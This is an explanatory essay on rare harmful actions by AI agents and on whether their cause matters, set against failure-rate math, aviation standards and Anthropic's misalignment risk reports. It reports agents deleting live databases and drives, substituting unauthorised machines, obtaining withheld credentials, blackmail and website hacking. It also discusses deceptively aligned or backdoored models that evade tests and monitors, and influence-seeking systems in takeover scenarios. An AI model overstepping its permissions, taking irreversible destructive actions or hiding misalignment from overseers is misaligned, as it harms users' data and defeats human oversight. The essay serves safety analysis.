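# Rare harmful actions by AI models, and whether their cause matters for safety

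## What a rare harmful action is, and what a disposition is

AI agents are language models connected to software that lets them run commands, edit files and send messages. Suppose a company gives an agent write access to the only copy of its customer records and, over the years, assigns it the same kind of housekeeping work a million times. The agent does the work in 999,999 runs, but in one run it permanently deletes the records.

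Something close to this happened on April 24, 2026, to PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the firm's live database and its backups with a single call to the cloud provider, Railway. Railway later restored the data. Nobody knows how many similar runs go well for each one that ends in a deletion like this.

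There are two competing views on how to judge a model that very rarely takes harmful actions. The reliability view applies to high-stakes settings, meaning deployments in which one or a few actions can cause irreparable damage. It holds that a model in those settings should be judged by the rate and severity of its harmful actions, whatever their cause. The disposition view holds that the cause matters most, because it determines whether failures happen together, recur and escalate.

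### From probabilities to a deleted file

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. A setting called temperature can concentrate the probabilities on the most likely tokens or spread them more evenly before the draw. At a temperature of 1.0, the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Near zero, it almost always picks the most likely token, and in the limiting case it always does, which is called greedy decoding.

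A model can give a harmful answer even when that answer is unlikely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B (a small open model from Meta) gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1.0, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

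The developer of an agent gives the model descriptions of some tools, and the model's output can then include a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and its arguments. The program around the model reads that text, carries out the call and adds the result to the input for the model's next output. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026) records a user's report that in November 2025 the agent in Google's coding tool Antigravity, while clearing a project's cache, ran the command `rmdir /s /q d:\` and wiped his whole D: drive. The same command would have been routine if it had named the project's cache folder, so the harm depended on a few tokens at the end. A press account in the database adds that the `/q` switch stops the system from asking for confirmation.

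A sampled action is one that an agent takes because of a random draw, and another draw might have produced a different action. The computer runs the drawn command the same way whether its probability was 0.99 or one in a million.

A trajectory is one complete run on a task, from the instruction to the last action, and it may contain hundreds of tool calls. If each of 200 calls had an independent chance of one in 200 million of destroying the records, the whole run would have a chance of about one in a million. But the calls are seldom independent, because each result changes what the model reads next, and an early mistake can make a later deletion much more likely than it was at the start.

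### The rate

Write x for a situation in which the agent starts work: the instruction, the files, the permissions, whatever else the model has in front of it. P(x) is the share of the agent's work that x makes up. P(harm | x) is the probability that a trajectory starting from x includes a harmful action of some stated kind. The rate is then

rate = Σₓ P(x) × P(harm | x)

or in words, the chance of harm in each situation, weighted by how often that situation comes up. Only the second factor belongs to the model (together with its tools and settings). The first belongs to the deployment, so a company that gives its agent a new sort of work can change the rate without touching the model.

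Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, show how a developer can estimate the sum without listing every x. They take a uniform sample of real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, have the new model write the next reply, and count the share of replies that a grading model marks as bad in a given way. The sampled conversations stand in for P(x), and the new replies stand in for P(harm | x). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses this method to estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that family, violates OpenAI's harassment policy about 8.6 times per 100,000 conversation turns. A rate per turn can look much smaller than a rate per trajectory for the same model. Agents are harder to sample this way because their tool calls change files and systems outside the conversation, so for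 coding work OpenAI has another model imitate the tools' responses.

At a rate of one deletion per million runs, a million runs produce one deletion on average. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one deletion is only about 63%, or 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, because some batches of a million would have none and others two or more.

### What the average leaves out

Greedy decoding would not eliminate rare harm, because such harm does not have to come from random sampling. With greedy decoding, ignoring small hardware effects, each P(harm | x) is either 0 or 1. The overall rate can still be one in a million if, in one situation in a million, the most likely command is destructive.

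Very different patterns of behavior can produce the same rate of harm. Suppose r is one in a million. Model A does harm at random, with P(harm | x) equal to r in every situation. Model B almost always does harm in the few situations that make up a share r of its work, and almost never elsewhere. The formula gives a rate of r for both models.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls P(harm | x) the elicitation probability when x is a single query, and defines three ways to summarise these probabilities. Worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among n queries. Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold. Aggregate risk is the chance of getting at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of n queries once. For a million situations drawn independently and a threshold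 of one half, the two imagined models compare as follows:

| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | one in a million | one in a million |
| Aggregate risk, before anyone knows which situations will come up | about 63% | about 63% |
| Worst-query risk | one in a million | close to 1 if a bad situation comes up, otherwise close to 0 |
| Behavior frequency | 0 | one in a million |

The rate and the aggregate risk are not enough to tell the models apart. Actual models can have very uneven patterns of harmful answers. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword their requests without trying to make them deceptive, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer one request harmfully rose from about one in a million to 19 in 100.

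A disposition, as the word is used here, is this whole pattern, the value of P(harm | x) for every x, together with what drives it. The driver needs its own mention because two models can share a pattern over all the work they currently do and still differ. Say that one version of Model B deletes records whenever a folder's name contains an odd character that it misreads. Another version deletes them whenever no person is watching. At the company in question the oddly named folders happen to belong to the night jobs, which nobody watches, so the two versions fail in exactly the same runs. Then the company hires a night shift, and only the misreading version goes on deleting. (Where the driver is an unwanted goal confined to certain situations, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) uses the term context-dependent misalignment, as against coherent misalignment, where a single such goal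 is at work in most of what the model does.)

### Slips, recklessness and misaligned goals

A slip is a harmful action that serves no goal and reflects no stable tendency. In July 2026, after users complained that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files, Willison (2026) quoted an explanation by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI. Sottiaux wrote that this happened most often when users had given the agent full access to their machine without protective isolation. The model tried to redefine `$HOME`, a variable that normally points to the user's personal folder, so that it would point to a temporary one. It then deleted the real `$HOME` by what he called "an honest mistake". The task didn't require deleting those files. Still, the case doesn't fit the definition of a slip perfectly, because a mistake that recurs whenever the same settings are combined begins to look like a tendency.

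A reckless action is one in which an agent disregards stated or obvious limits to finish its assigned task. OpenAI reports a case from its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol. A user had authorised the deletion of three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. When the model could not find those names where it looked, it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost. OpenAI attributes such misbehaviour in coding mostly to models being too eager to complete the task and reading instructions too permissively, so that they treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed.

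A hypothetical example of an action from a misaligned goal is a model planting a backdoor in code to help future misaligned models, which is one of the risk pathways Anthropic assesses. Similarly, in the company with the single copy of its records, an agent with the unwanted goal of escaping supervision might delete the records because they include logs of its earlier actions.

Recklessness is neither an accident nor hostile intent, though people often argue about such incidents as if those were the only options. A reckless agent pursues the task its user set and has no hidden aim, but its P(harm | x) is higher when something blocks the task and a forbidden shortcut is available. This pattern makes recklessness a disposition in the full sense. Developers classify it differently depending on what they want to track. Anthropic's threat model covers harm from a misaligned action whether or not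 the model intends it, and leaves out "honest mistakes", so it groups recklessness with misaligned goals. OpenAI reserves the top grade of its severity scale for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan, and puts deleting cloud data without the user's approval one grade lower.

A real incident can be hard to classify. The agent at PocketOS hit a credentials problem in a test environment, found a digital key in an unrelated file, and used it to delete storage that turned out to hold the live database. The wrong guess about the storage looks like a slip, but using the key looks reckless. The agent later produced text admitting that it had guessed and acted without permission. Live Science cautions that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the current conversation. The admission is therefore weak evidence of what drove the deletion.

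### What "regardless of disposition" can mean

The claim that a rare harmful action matters regardless of the model's disposition is really three claims, and people slide between them.

When an agent deletes a company's records, the damage is the same whether the agent mistyped a path, ignored a warning because the disk was full, or wanted to get rid of its logs. People who hold either view accept this.

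A stronger claim is that expected damage depends only on rate and severity. If severity is the average damage per harmful action, the expected damage over N runs is N × rate × severity. With a million runs, a rate of one in a million and records worth $10 million, the expected damage is $10 million for both Model A and Model B. People who hold the reliability view think these quantities are what a decision about a high-stakes deployment needs. People who hold the disposition view accept the calculation but argue that the cause affects the numbers. The rate was measured for one mix of situations and may change if the mix does. Severity may be higher if something about the model makes harmful actions more likely at the worst moments. Ten failures at once may also do more than ten times the damage of one.

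The remaining claim is that the right precautions are the same whatever the cause. A backup that the agent cannot reach limits the loss from a mistyped path, a reckless clean-up or a deliberate deletion. On the reliability view, precautions in general should work like this. On the disposition view, many measures work against one cause and fail against another. An "are you sure?" prompt may catch a mistyped path, but an agent that has already chosen to override the limits will confirm.

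Neither of the disputed claims implies the other. A company that cannot find out which cause it faces may sensibly take the same precautions against all of them, even though it believes some would do far more damage than others. A company convinced that a slip-prone model and a reckless one carry equal expected damage may still want a path check for the slip-prone model and retraining for the reckless one, because each is the cheaper fix for its problem.

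## The case that only the rate and severity of harmful actions count

People who hold the reliability view can make their case without mentioning a model's goals:

1. Some of the actions that a deployed agent can take are irreversible.
2. On every run there is some chance that the agent takes such an action when it shouldn't.
3. Companies run the same model on an enormous number of tasks, so the chance comes round again and again.
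4. The damage doesn't depend on why the agent took the action.
5. So whoever deploys the agent has to bound the worst case. They must keep either the probability of such an action or the damage it can do below some limit, whatever might cause it.

When a model samples its actions, there is always some chance of a harmful one, because every token has a probability above zero (unless the developer discards the least likely tokens before sampling, as many do). But that chance can be too small to matter. If the probability of deleting the company's records were one in 10⁴⁰ per run, nobody could run the agent often enough for this to be a realistic risk. The case therefore depends on how the probability compares with the number of runs, and on whether anyone can repair the damage.

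### Low stakes and high stakes

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a kind of deployment in which these worries mostly go away. He calls a situation low-stakes if people have little reason to care about any small number of an AI system's decisions, and care only about its average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model.

When an agent that sorts customers' emails into departments misroutes one, the mistake wastes a few minutes. If the company launches a new product and the agent starts sending complaints about it to the wrong department, the staff correct the mistakes, the developer trains the model on the corrections, and the errors gradually disappear. Nobody has to foresee the new product or find out why the model misread the emails, as long as the corrections are right.

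Christiano states the goal as a bound. Let T be the number of decisions. Let ρ be the most that one decision can change the expected value of what follows, supposing that the system behaves well from then on. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before training on a decision takes effect. The system's total loss, compared with that of an aligned model, should stay within a constant multiple of

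ρ × k × √T

Since √T grows more slowly than T, the bound on the loss per decision shrinks as decisions accumulate. Suppose a misrouted email costs at most $1 and 100 emails pass before a correction takes effect. Without its constant factor, the bound is $100,000 over a million emails, or ten cents per email. Over 100 million emails, it is $1 million, or one cent per email.

If the company gives the agent write access to the only copy of records worth $10 million, a single decision can destroy them all, so ρ is $10 million and the bound is far larger than everything the company owns. The bound still holds, but it is too large to give any assurance. Retraining the model after the deletion might prevent another one, but it would not recover the records.

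Even for low stakes, the guarantee rests partly on experimental evidence. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts a model slightly after each batch of examples. The proof covers convex problems, where training can't get stuck at a solution that only beats those close to it. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, but Christiano expects a similar result because experiments so far fit the theory. He also warns that low-stakes settings can be dangerous, because things can go wrong through many small steps if people can't understand what an AI system is doing.

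The distinction suits the reliability view because it describes the setting rather than the model. A company doesn't need to know its agent's goals to see that the agent holds the only copy of something. But Christiano drew the distinction to isolate the problem of finding a good training objective, and he doesn't claim that goals stop mattering when the stakes are high.

### What adversarial training leaves behind

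If developers can't wait for a catastrophe before retraining a model, they can try to provoke catastrophic behavior in the laboratory. In adversarial training, a red team (people or programs that attack a model to test it) looks for inputs that cause such behavior. The developer then trains the model until those inputs no longer have that effect.

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, lists three ways in which catastrophic behavior can survive red-teaming. Users may accidentally enter inputs that the red team never considered. They may also search for such inputs with more resources than the red team had. Finally, a capable model may deliberately behave well whenever it suspects it is in training, and only this third way requires something to be wrong with the model's goals.

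The Center therefore wants to estimate the probability that an input from some source leads to a catastrophe, even when nobody has found such an input. Suppose each prompt a red team writes has a one in ten billion chance of causing a catastrophe. After a million prompts, the team will almost certainly have found nothing. If users' prompts carried the same risk, a service with ten million runs a day would still cause a catastrophe about every three years.

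An estimate like this would cover both slips and hidden goals. The Alignment Research Center considers a deceptively aligned model, which has harmful goals but pretends to be harmless during training. Such a model would occasionally mistake a test for real use, so its probability of catastrophe would be higher than a harmless model's, even if it were still tiny. This supports the reliability view, because a single number would reflect a bad disposition without anyone having to diagnose it. But the Center also believes that catastrophic actions are too complex for a model to take by accident, and it expects harmful intent to raise the probability a great deal, so its position doesn't support the claim that causes are irrelevant. The Center also doesn't yet have a method that beats existing ones in experiments.

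### How rare is rare enough

Write p for the probability that a run includes an irreparable harmful action. The chance of at least one in N independent runs is then

1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−Np), so it depends almost entirely on Np, the average number of events. Suppose a model performs ten million trajectories a day.

| Probability per run (p) | Average number of events per day | Chance of at least one in a day | Chance of at least one in a year |
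|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 1 | about 63% | almost 100% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | about 1% | about 97% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0001 | about 0.01% | about 3.6% |

A developer who tested the model a hundred thousand times would probably see nothing wrong at any of these rates. At one in ten million, someone would still suffer an irreparable loss on nearly two days out of three, and even at one in a billion, a year without such a loss would be unlikely.

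To keep the chance below 1% over a billion runs, p can be at most about 10⁻¹¹. At ten million runs a day, a billion runs take only 100 days. The same formula works for single actions instead of runs.

These figures depend on whether failures are independent. If the failures at p = 10⁻⁷ always came in batches of ten, the average would still be one a day, but the chance of any failure on a given day would drop from 63% to about 10%. Someone who cares only about avoiding the first catastrophe should therefore prefer batches, while someone who could survive one loss but not ten should prefer independent failures.

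### Targets in aviation and industry

Engineers are familiar with failure rates like 10⁻⁹. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance for makers of transport aircraft, sets the acceptable probability of a failure according to how severe its effects would be. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the regulator's target as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Sofema Aviation Services (2024), a training company, says European rules set the same limit.

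For industrial equipment, the international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels. At the strictest, a protective function that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown, may fail dangerously on fewer than one in 10,000 demands. A function that works continuously may do so less than once in 100 million hours. (Rabanser and colleagues list the strictest limit as 10⁻⁵, which is the lower edge of the band for rare demands, not the upper one.)

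These figures are rates per hour, so comparing them with an agent's rate per run requires a conversion. If a run takes six minutes, ten million runs a day make a million hours of work a day. An agent that met the aviation target, with one irreparable action per billion hours, would then have about a 31% chance of taking at least one such action in a year. At this scale, the aviation target would not be strict enough for harm that nobody can accept even once.

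Aviation rules also limit severity directly. According to Sofema Aviation Services, designers must assume that any single part may fail during any flight "regardless of its probability", and must ensure that the failure would not be catastrophic. The FAA explains that brake failures, for example, happen in such varied circumstances that nobody can determine their frequency systematically. The rule therefore requires that no single brake-system failure more than double the stopping distance when braking on the runway. The regulator judges this safe enough without analysing how the failure came about. This is probably the best engineering precedent for the reliability view, because it works even when the rate is unknown.

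The numerical targets are a weaker precedent. The software company itemis points out that the figures in IEC 61508 apply to random hardware failures, such as a worn-out component. It says that systematic faults, such as those in software or its specification, can't be meaningfully assigned a probability, which is why the standard adds requirements for how engineers develop and test the system. Model A's random slips resemble the failure of a worn component, while Model B looks more like a fault in the specification. So engineers set the goal by severity, but they consider causes when deciding what counts as evidence that they have met it.

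*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* argues that when an AI system is working against the people who check it, they can't take comfort in only a small share of its possible actions being devastating, because it will look for exactly those. Training isn't aimed at producing a harmful model, so what matters there is how common harmful models are among those it might produce. If the same contrast applies to deployed agents, a low p is the right goal for slips, but bounding the worst case for an agent that wants to do harm requires closing every route it might find. A company that can't tell which problem it faces can prepare for the hostile agent, but closing every route may be very expensive.

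### Whether better models solve the problem

These probabilities might fall as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve web browsing and handling files, and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, injected faults such as failed tool calls, and asked each agent how confident it was in its result.

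The researchers scored the consistency of an agent's outcomes on each task as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds gets 1, and so does one that always fails. An agent that succeeds three times out of five gets only 0.04. Many agents scored poorly even though the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so, perhaps because they have more ways of going about a task.

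Accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness to disturbances and the agent's ability to predict its own failures. Over the 24 months, reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the general tasks.

But the overall score leaves out safety, the dimension most relevant here. The researchers measure safety as 1 minus the product of how often an agent breaks a rule and how severe its violations are on average. They report it separately because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the other 1% could look fine in an average. The newest models did improve on this measure, breaking rules much less often and rarely committing severe violations. However, the study is far too small to detect harm at a rate of one in a million, and it relied on another language model to judge the violations. Its results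 are good evidence that capability doesn't automatically bring consistency, but much weaker evidence that severe harm isn't becoming rarer.

In March 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor and three colleagues presented results from an earlier version of the study to a US standards agency. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) argues that agents "need not be misaligned to pose a threat". Its example is an airline agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts and refuses it in the other two. It estimates that autonomous work in critical infrastructure will need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%, and says that no agent at the time came close. At ten million runs a day, a 99.999% success rate would still leave 100 failures daily, though most would be far less serious than an irreparable loss.

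Even if harmful actions really are becoming rarer, total risk can still rise. In April 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected customers, as its best-aligned model so far on almost every measure it had. It also thought the model probably posed more alignment-related risk than any it had released before. It explained this by comparing the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in more danger because people hire her for harder climbs and she can take them to more remote places.

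Anthropic gives three reasons why the comparison fits. A more capable model can do more harm when it acts on a bad goal or a dangerous misunderstanding. It often solves problems in ways that an ordinary user finds hard to follow, so casual oversight works less well. And because it usually does good work, people give it more powerful tools and watch it less. If the rate of harmful actions falls to a tenth of what it was, but people run the model five times as often and the average harmful action does four times as much damage, expected damage doubles.

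The guide argument is Anthropic's informed judgment, and nobody has measured the increase in risk it describes. Anthropic could point to incidents, though, in which earlier versions of the model took reckless shortcuts during testing and internal use, and it called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic also considers the cause of harmful actions. It assesses separately how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed, and its assessment of the first relies heavily on evidence that the model has no dangerous hidden goals.

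Anthropic reports that the later Claude Opus 4.8 has an alignment profile similar to Mythos Preview's and takes substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. In behavioral tests, it found Mythos 5 roughly comparable to Opus 4.8. If the guide argument is right, results like these can't show whether total risk has risen or fallen, because that also depends on what people now let the models do.

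### Recoverable damage and limited permissions

Critics can object that most harmful actions are not catastrophes. Someone restores the file or reverses the payment, and the developer learns from the incident. Railway, for example, recovered the data that the agent at PocketOS had deleted. Anthropic makes a similar point about sabotage of selected pieces of safety research, one of the more worrying things a model might do. It expects that people could undo most of the harm if they caught the sabotage reasonably quickly, and that catching even a small share of the attempts would probably be enough, because people would then look for the rest.

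This objection lowers the numbers, often by a lot. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action once in ten million runs, and only one in a thousand of those actions is irreparable. Then p for irreparable harm is 10⁻¹⁰, and at ten million runs a day, the chance of at least one irreparable loss in a year is about 31%. That is much better than a near certainty, but a bank or a hospital would hardly accept a 31% chance of losing its records.

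Whether an action can be undone also depends on the circumstances. A deletion that would be a nuisance with a separate backup is a disaster if the only backup is on the same storage. Much of Anthropic's monitoring reviews a model's actions after the fact, which the company says is unsuitable for actions that can't be undone. Backups and undo functions are therefore among the best tools available under the reliability view, and the Princeton University letter calls them especially critical where no person checks an agent's work before it takes effect. But they don't help once someone has read a leaked secret.

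The other objection to the argument is that not every run could end in disaster, because severity depends on the permissions people grant. An agent that can only read files, for example, can't delete them. If 1% of the ten million daily runs have permissions that allow irreparable damage, only 100,000 runs a day could cause it. At p = 10⁻⁹, the chance of such damage at least once in a year then falls from 97% to about 3.6%, the same drop as from making the model a hundred times more reliable.

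People who hold the reliability view can accept this, since severity is already half of their formula. Anthropic also says that the likelihood of serious harm depends on how people use its models. It would consider such harm very unlikely from models that can't reliably carry out complex technical work and that people review closely, and more likely from models that routinely do major technical work with little supervision. But useful agents tend to need broad access. Even without permission to manage access controls inside Anthropic, Mythos Preview had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company was assessing.

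The calculation with 1% of runs also assumes that the agent has only the access it was given. Earlier versions of Mythos Preview sometimes obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately kept from them. The damage such an agent could do depends on the access it can obtain, which may be much more than it was given. A slip-prone agent with read-only access will probably stay harmless, but a reckless one may look for a way to get write access. In that case, the company can't work out the severity without knowing something about the agent's disposition.

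## The case that the cause decides how much danger there is

Model A does harm at random and Model B does it in a few particular situations, but both do it at the same rate of one in a million runs. Suppose each has deleted a company's records once. The developer restores the files, recreates the exact situation and runs each model in it another 100 times. Model A has about one chance in 10,000 of deleting the records again, since 100 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁴. Model B will almost certainly delete them again, probably in nearly every run.

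The disposition view starts from this difference. The two models fail at the same rate, but only Model B's failures help predict where the next one will occur, and even one of them helps a great deal.

Failures are *correlated* if learning of one makes another more probable, so that P(run 2 fails | run 1 fails) is greater than P(run 2 fails). Suppose a company keeps three copies of its records, assigns a separate instance of the agent to each, and gives all three agents the same instruction every night. On average, the company would lose all three copies on one night in 10¹⁸ with Model A, but on one night in a million with Model B, because an instruction that sets off one agent sets off the others. The shared instruction is then a common cause of the three failures. If the three agents had unrelated jobs, Model B's failures would be as independent as Model A's.

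A failure *recurs* if it happens again whenever the same circumstances do. An advantage of recurrence is that Model B's developer, unlike Model A's, can reproduce the failure, look for what sets it off and check whether a fix works.

Failures *escalate* if they become more frequent or more severe over time because of what drives them. The 100 reruns can't show whether this will happen. The version of Model B that deletes records whenever nobody is watching is one example. If the company lets unwatched jobs grow from one in a million of the agent's jobs to one in a hundred, the rate of deletions rises 10,000-fold. An agent might also use one harmful action to prepare for a worse one, for example by taking a password that opens more systems.

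### From a single prompt to a constant goal

In its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic explains why it matters how much of a model's behavior an unwanted goal affects. It calls a model coherently misaligned if the whole assistant is well described as a single, broadly consistent misaligned agent. In such a model, computations that people would consider misaligned help cause most of what the assistant does. Its behavior may still look fine in many situations, because such an agent can be careful and covert.

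A model with context-dependent misalignment is better described as a collection of sub-agents that different situations bring out, at least one of which is misaligned. When a situation doesn't bring out a misaligned sub-agent, the assistant is actually safe and isn't pretending to be. One possible source of the misalignment is pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Anthropic believes that Claude models acting as agents have resorted to blackmail because later training didn't sufficiently suppress something they learned in pretraining.

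Most misaligned models would fall somewhere between fully coherent misalignment and misalignment that only a single unique prompt brings out, with low probability. Anthropic suggests the fraction of possible inputs that set off misaligned computations as a rough measure of coherence. Nobody can measure this today, since it would take perfect tools for reading a model's internal workings. Anthropic adds that even with such tools, it might not be obvious which reasoning to call misaligned.

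A model can score high on this measure and still rarely cause harm, because the measure counts inputs on which a misaligned goal plays some part, whether or not harm follows. A misaligned model might deliberately keep its harmful actions rare to avoid attention, so the rarity of a harmful action doesn't prove that it was an accident.

### Why coherence could make the damage worse

Anthropic gives four arguments for expecting more severe harm from more coherent misalignment, but nobody has measured the effects they describe.

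A model whose goal is always present can act on its best opportunity, so it can do more damage than a model that fails at random, even if both cause harm equally rarely. Suppose that a deletion would cost $10 million in ten runs out of a million, and $100 in all the others. Two agents each delete something once in those million runs. If the first agent's deletion falls on a random run, its expected cost is about $200. If the second agent wants to do damage and can recognise the ten critical runs, its deletion costs $10 million.

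Anthropic thinks the cause matters most for harms like sabotaging important research, where a few rare moments may account for most of the possible damage. If a model misbehaves only in response to a narrow trigger, that trigger might not occur in any of those moments. Anthropic expects that situations that trigger bad behavior will only rarely also be good opportunities for it, but grants that this is possible.

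Small harmful actions can also add up. A coherently misaligned model could take a minor step in one session to make a more serious one possible in another. A narrowly misaligned model could do this only if its first bad action gave it a lot of control over what it reads in later sessions, or if the same trigger turned up reliably in many similar sessions.

Anthropic considers the first of these unlikely in its own offices. An agent that came across a trigger while coding could try to pass it on by editing shared code, sending internal messages or asking people to post something online. Automated monitors or employees read all of these text channels. If the triggering text reached hundreds of copies of the model over a few days, somebody would probably notice. Noticing it then helps against attacks that take days and damage that people can repair.

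The cause also matters because of how training works. A model that is misaligned on most inputs will often show it during training, and the developer will penalise whatever the training process can detect. Any misalignment that survives is more likely to be a kind that the people and programs checking the model mistake for alignment. A narrow fault that never came up in training has not been selected in this way, so it may be obvious when it finally appears. However, this argument applies only if the misalignment survives, and the developer has more chances to remove misalignment that shows up often in training.

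The last reason is that people can use agents to check one another. Anthropic says that an agent that misbehaves only very rarely is still useful as a checker, provided that its failures are independent of those of the agents it checks. Dung and Mai similarly argue that several layers of AI safety methods, each of which may fail, give protection only to the extent that they don't fail together. If one copy of Model B did the work and another checked it, the instruction that set off the first might also set off the second, and the check would then fail exactly when the company needed it, however rarely that happened.

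### What tests find and what they miss

Coherent misalignment has one feature that favours the developer, which is that it should be easier to find. Suppose testers try n inputs at random and notice misalignment whenever an input brings it out. If a fraction f of all inputs does so, the chance that they find nothing is

(1 − f)^n

If f is one half, testing ten inputs leaves about a 0.1% chance of finding nothing. If f is one in a million, testing even 100,000 inputs leaves about a 90% chance. In real tests the chance may be lower, because testers deliberately look for suspicious inputs, or higher, because a coherent model may hide its goal. But Anthropic expects that a model with a widespread goal would probably reveal it somewhere, perhaps by mentioning it while reasoning in text before an answer, or by misbehaving in a honeypot, a test that offers a tempting opportunity to misbehave.

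A model with a narrow fault could pass the same tests without deception, since it would be aligned on almost everything the testers tried. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, describes models that pass standard safety evaluations but have hidden triggers that evaluators don't know to test. Anthropic therefore treats its audits as better evidence about coherent misalignment than about the narrow kind, for which it relies more on monitoring and on trial use by its own staff. It says some risk remains, because a backdoor planted by tampering with training data would be especially hard to catch in an audit, and because its staff might start using a model in a new way that brings out behavior nobody has seen.

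Testing can reverse which kind of misalignment is more dangerous. For example, the two kinds might be equally likely to arise, with coherent misalignment doing 100 times as much damage. If tests catch 999 in 1,000 cases of coherent misalignment but almost none of narrow misalignment, then narrow misalignment accounts for about ten times as much expected damage among the models that pass. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a developer can't assume that coherent misalignment poses most of the remaining danger just because it would do more damage.

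In August 2026 Anthropic revised its classification. According to the blogger thezvi's paraphrase in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), misalignment now counts as coherent if it serves some goal, and as pervasive if a wide range of inputs brings it out. Separating the two is an improvement, because a model could pursue a goal competently even if only a rare situation brought it out. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a summary of the same report, says that Anthropic assesses pervasive and context-dependent misalignment separately. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that there is severe pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about. It also expects little harm from severe context-dependent misalignment, but is less confident about this. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its overall estimate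 of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

thezvi doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous, and suspects that it might even be worse. The context could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it, or that it stands to gain a lot by acting. A trigger like that might cover very few inputs and still pick out the ten critical runs in the example above. I.e. severity depends on which inputs bring out the misalignment at least as much as on how many do. The objection counts against Anthropic's measure of coherence, but it makes the cause more important, because someone would have to know what the trigger is to judge the danger.

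thezvi is also skeptical that Anthropic would notice severe misalignment if it occurred. In one of its evaluations, a model had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found this out only through a large review that it began after events at OpenAI.

### Christiano's scenario of correlated failure

An older form of the argument appears in Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), a post about what he expects to happen if developers can't get AI systems to try to do what people want. Its first part describes a slow decline, in which AI systems become very good at improving whatever people can measure, such as reported life satisfaction, at the expense of what those people care about. The second part describes a sudden breakdown.

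In Christiano's account, training searches through a huge number of policies, or ways of choosing actions, and keeps those that score well. Once these policies understand the world well enough, some may seek influence. They will score well too, because doing good work is a sensible way to gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often this would happen. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, which makes it seem likely. But training changes successful policies gradually, so it might arrive at roughly the right behavior before any policy was sophisticated enough to profit from pretending. If influence-seeking systems do survive, giving more responsibility to systems that seem nice will only make seeming nice the best strategy. (Anthropic's point about training is similar.)

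For a while these systems are mostly useful. Occasionally one fails badly, such as when an automated company takes money and disappears. If people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would warn them of a larger one. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover from "a correlated automation failure". The incentives then change, and systems that behaved well to gain influence give more weight to the influence they could have after a catastrophe.

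Christiano expects the breakdown to come when people are already vulnerable, for example during a war or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, a few automated systems respond badly to a local shock and make it worse. This pushes other systems further from the conditions they were trained in, so they start failing too, and frightened people make mistakes.

Only part of this story needs a bad goal, because the cascade could also happen to well-meaning systems that work badly in unfamiliar conditions. The change in incentives affects only systems that already sought influence. Christiano says the immediate consequences might be hard to tell from other breakdowns of complex systems. He thinks the key difference comes afterwards, when people are left with powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably can't get rid of. The post gives reasons for its scenario but contains no experiments,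 and Christiano warns that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely.

### How much of the argument needs a bad goal

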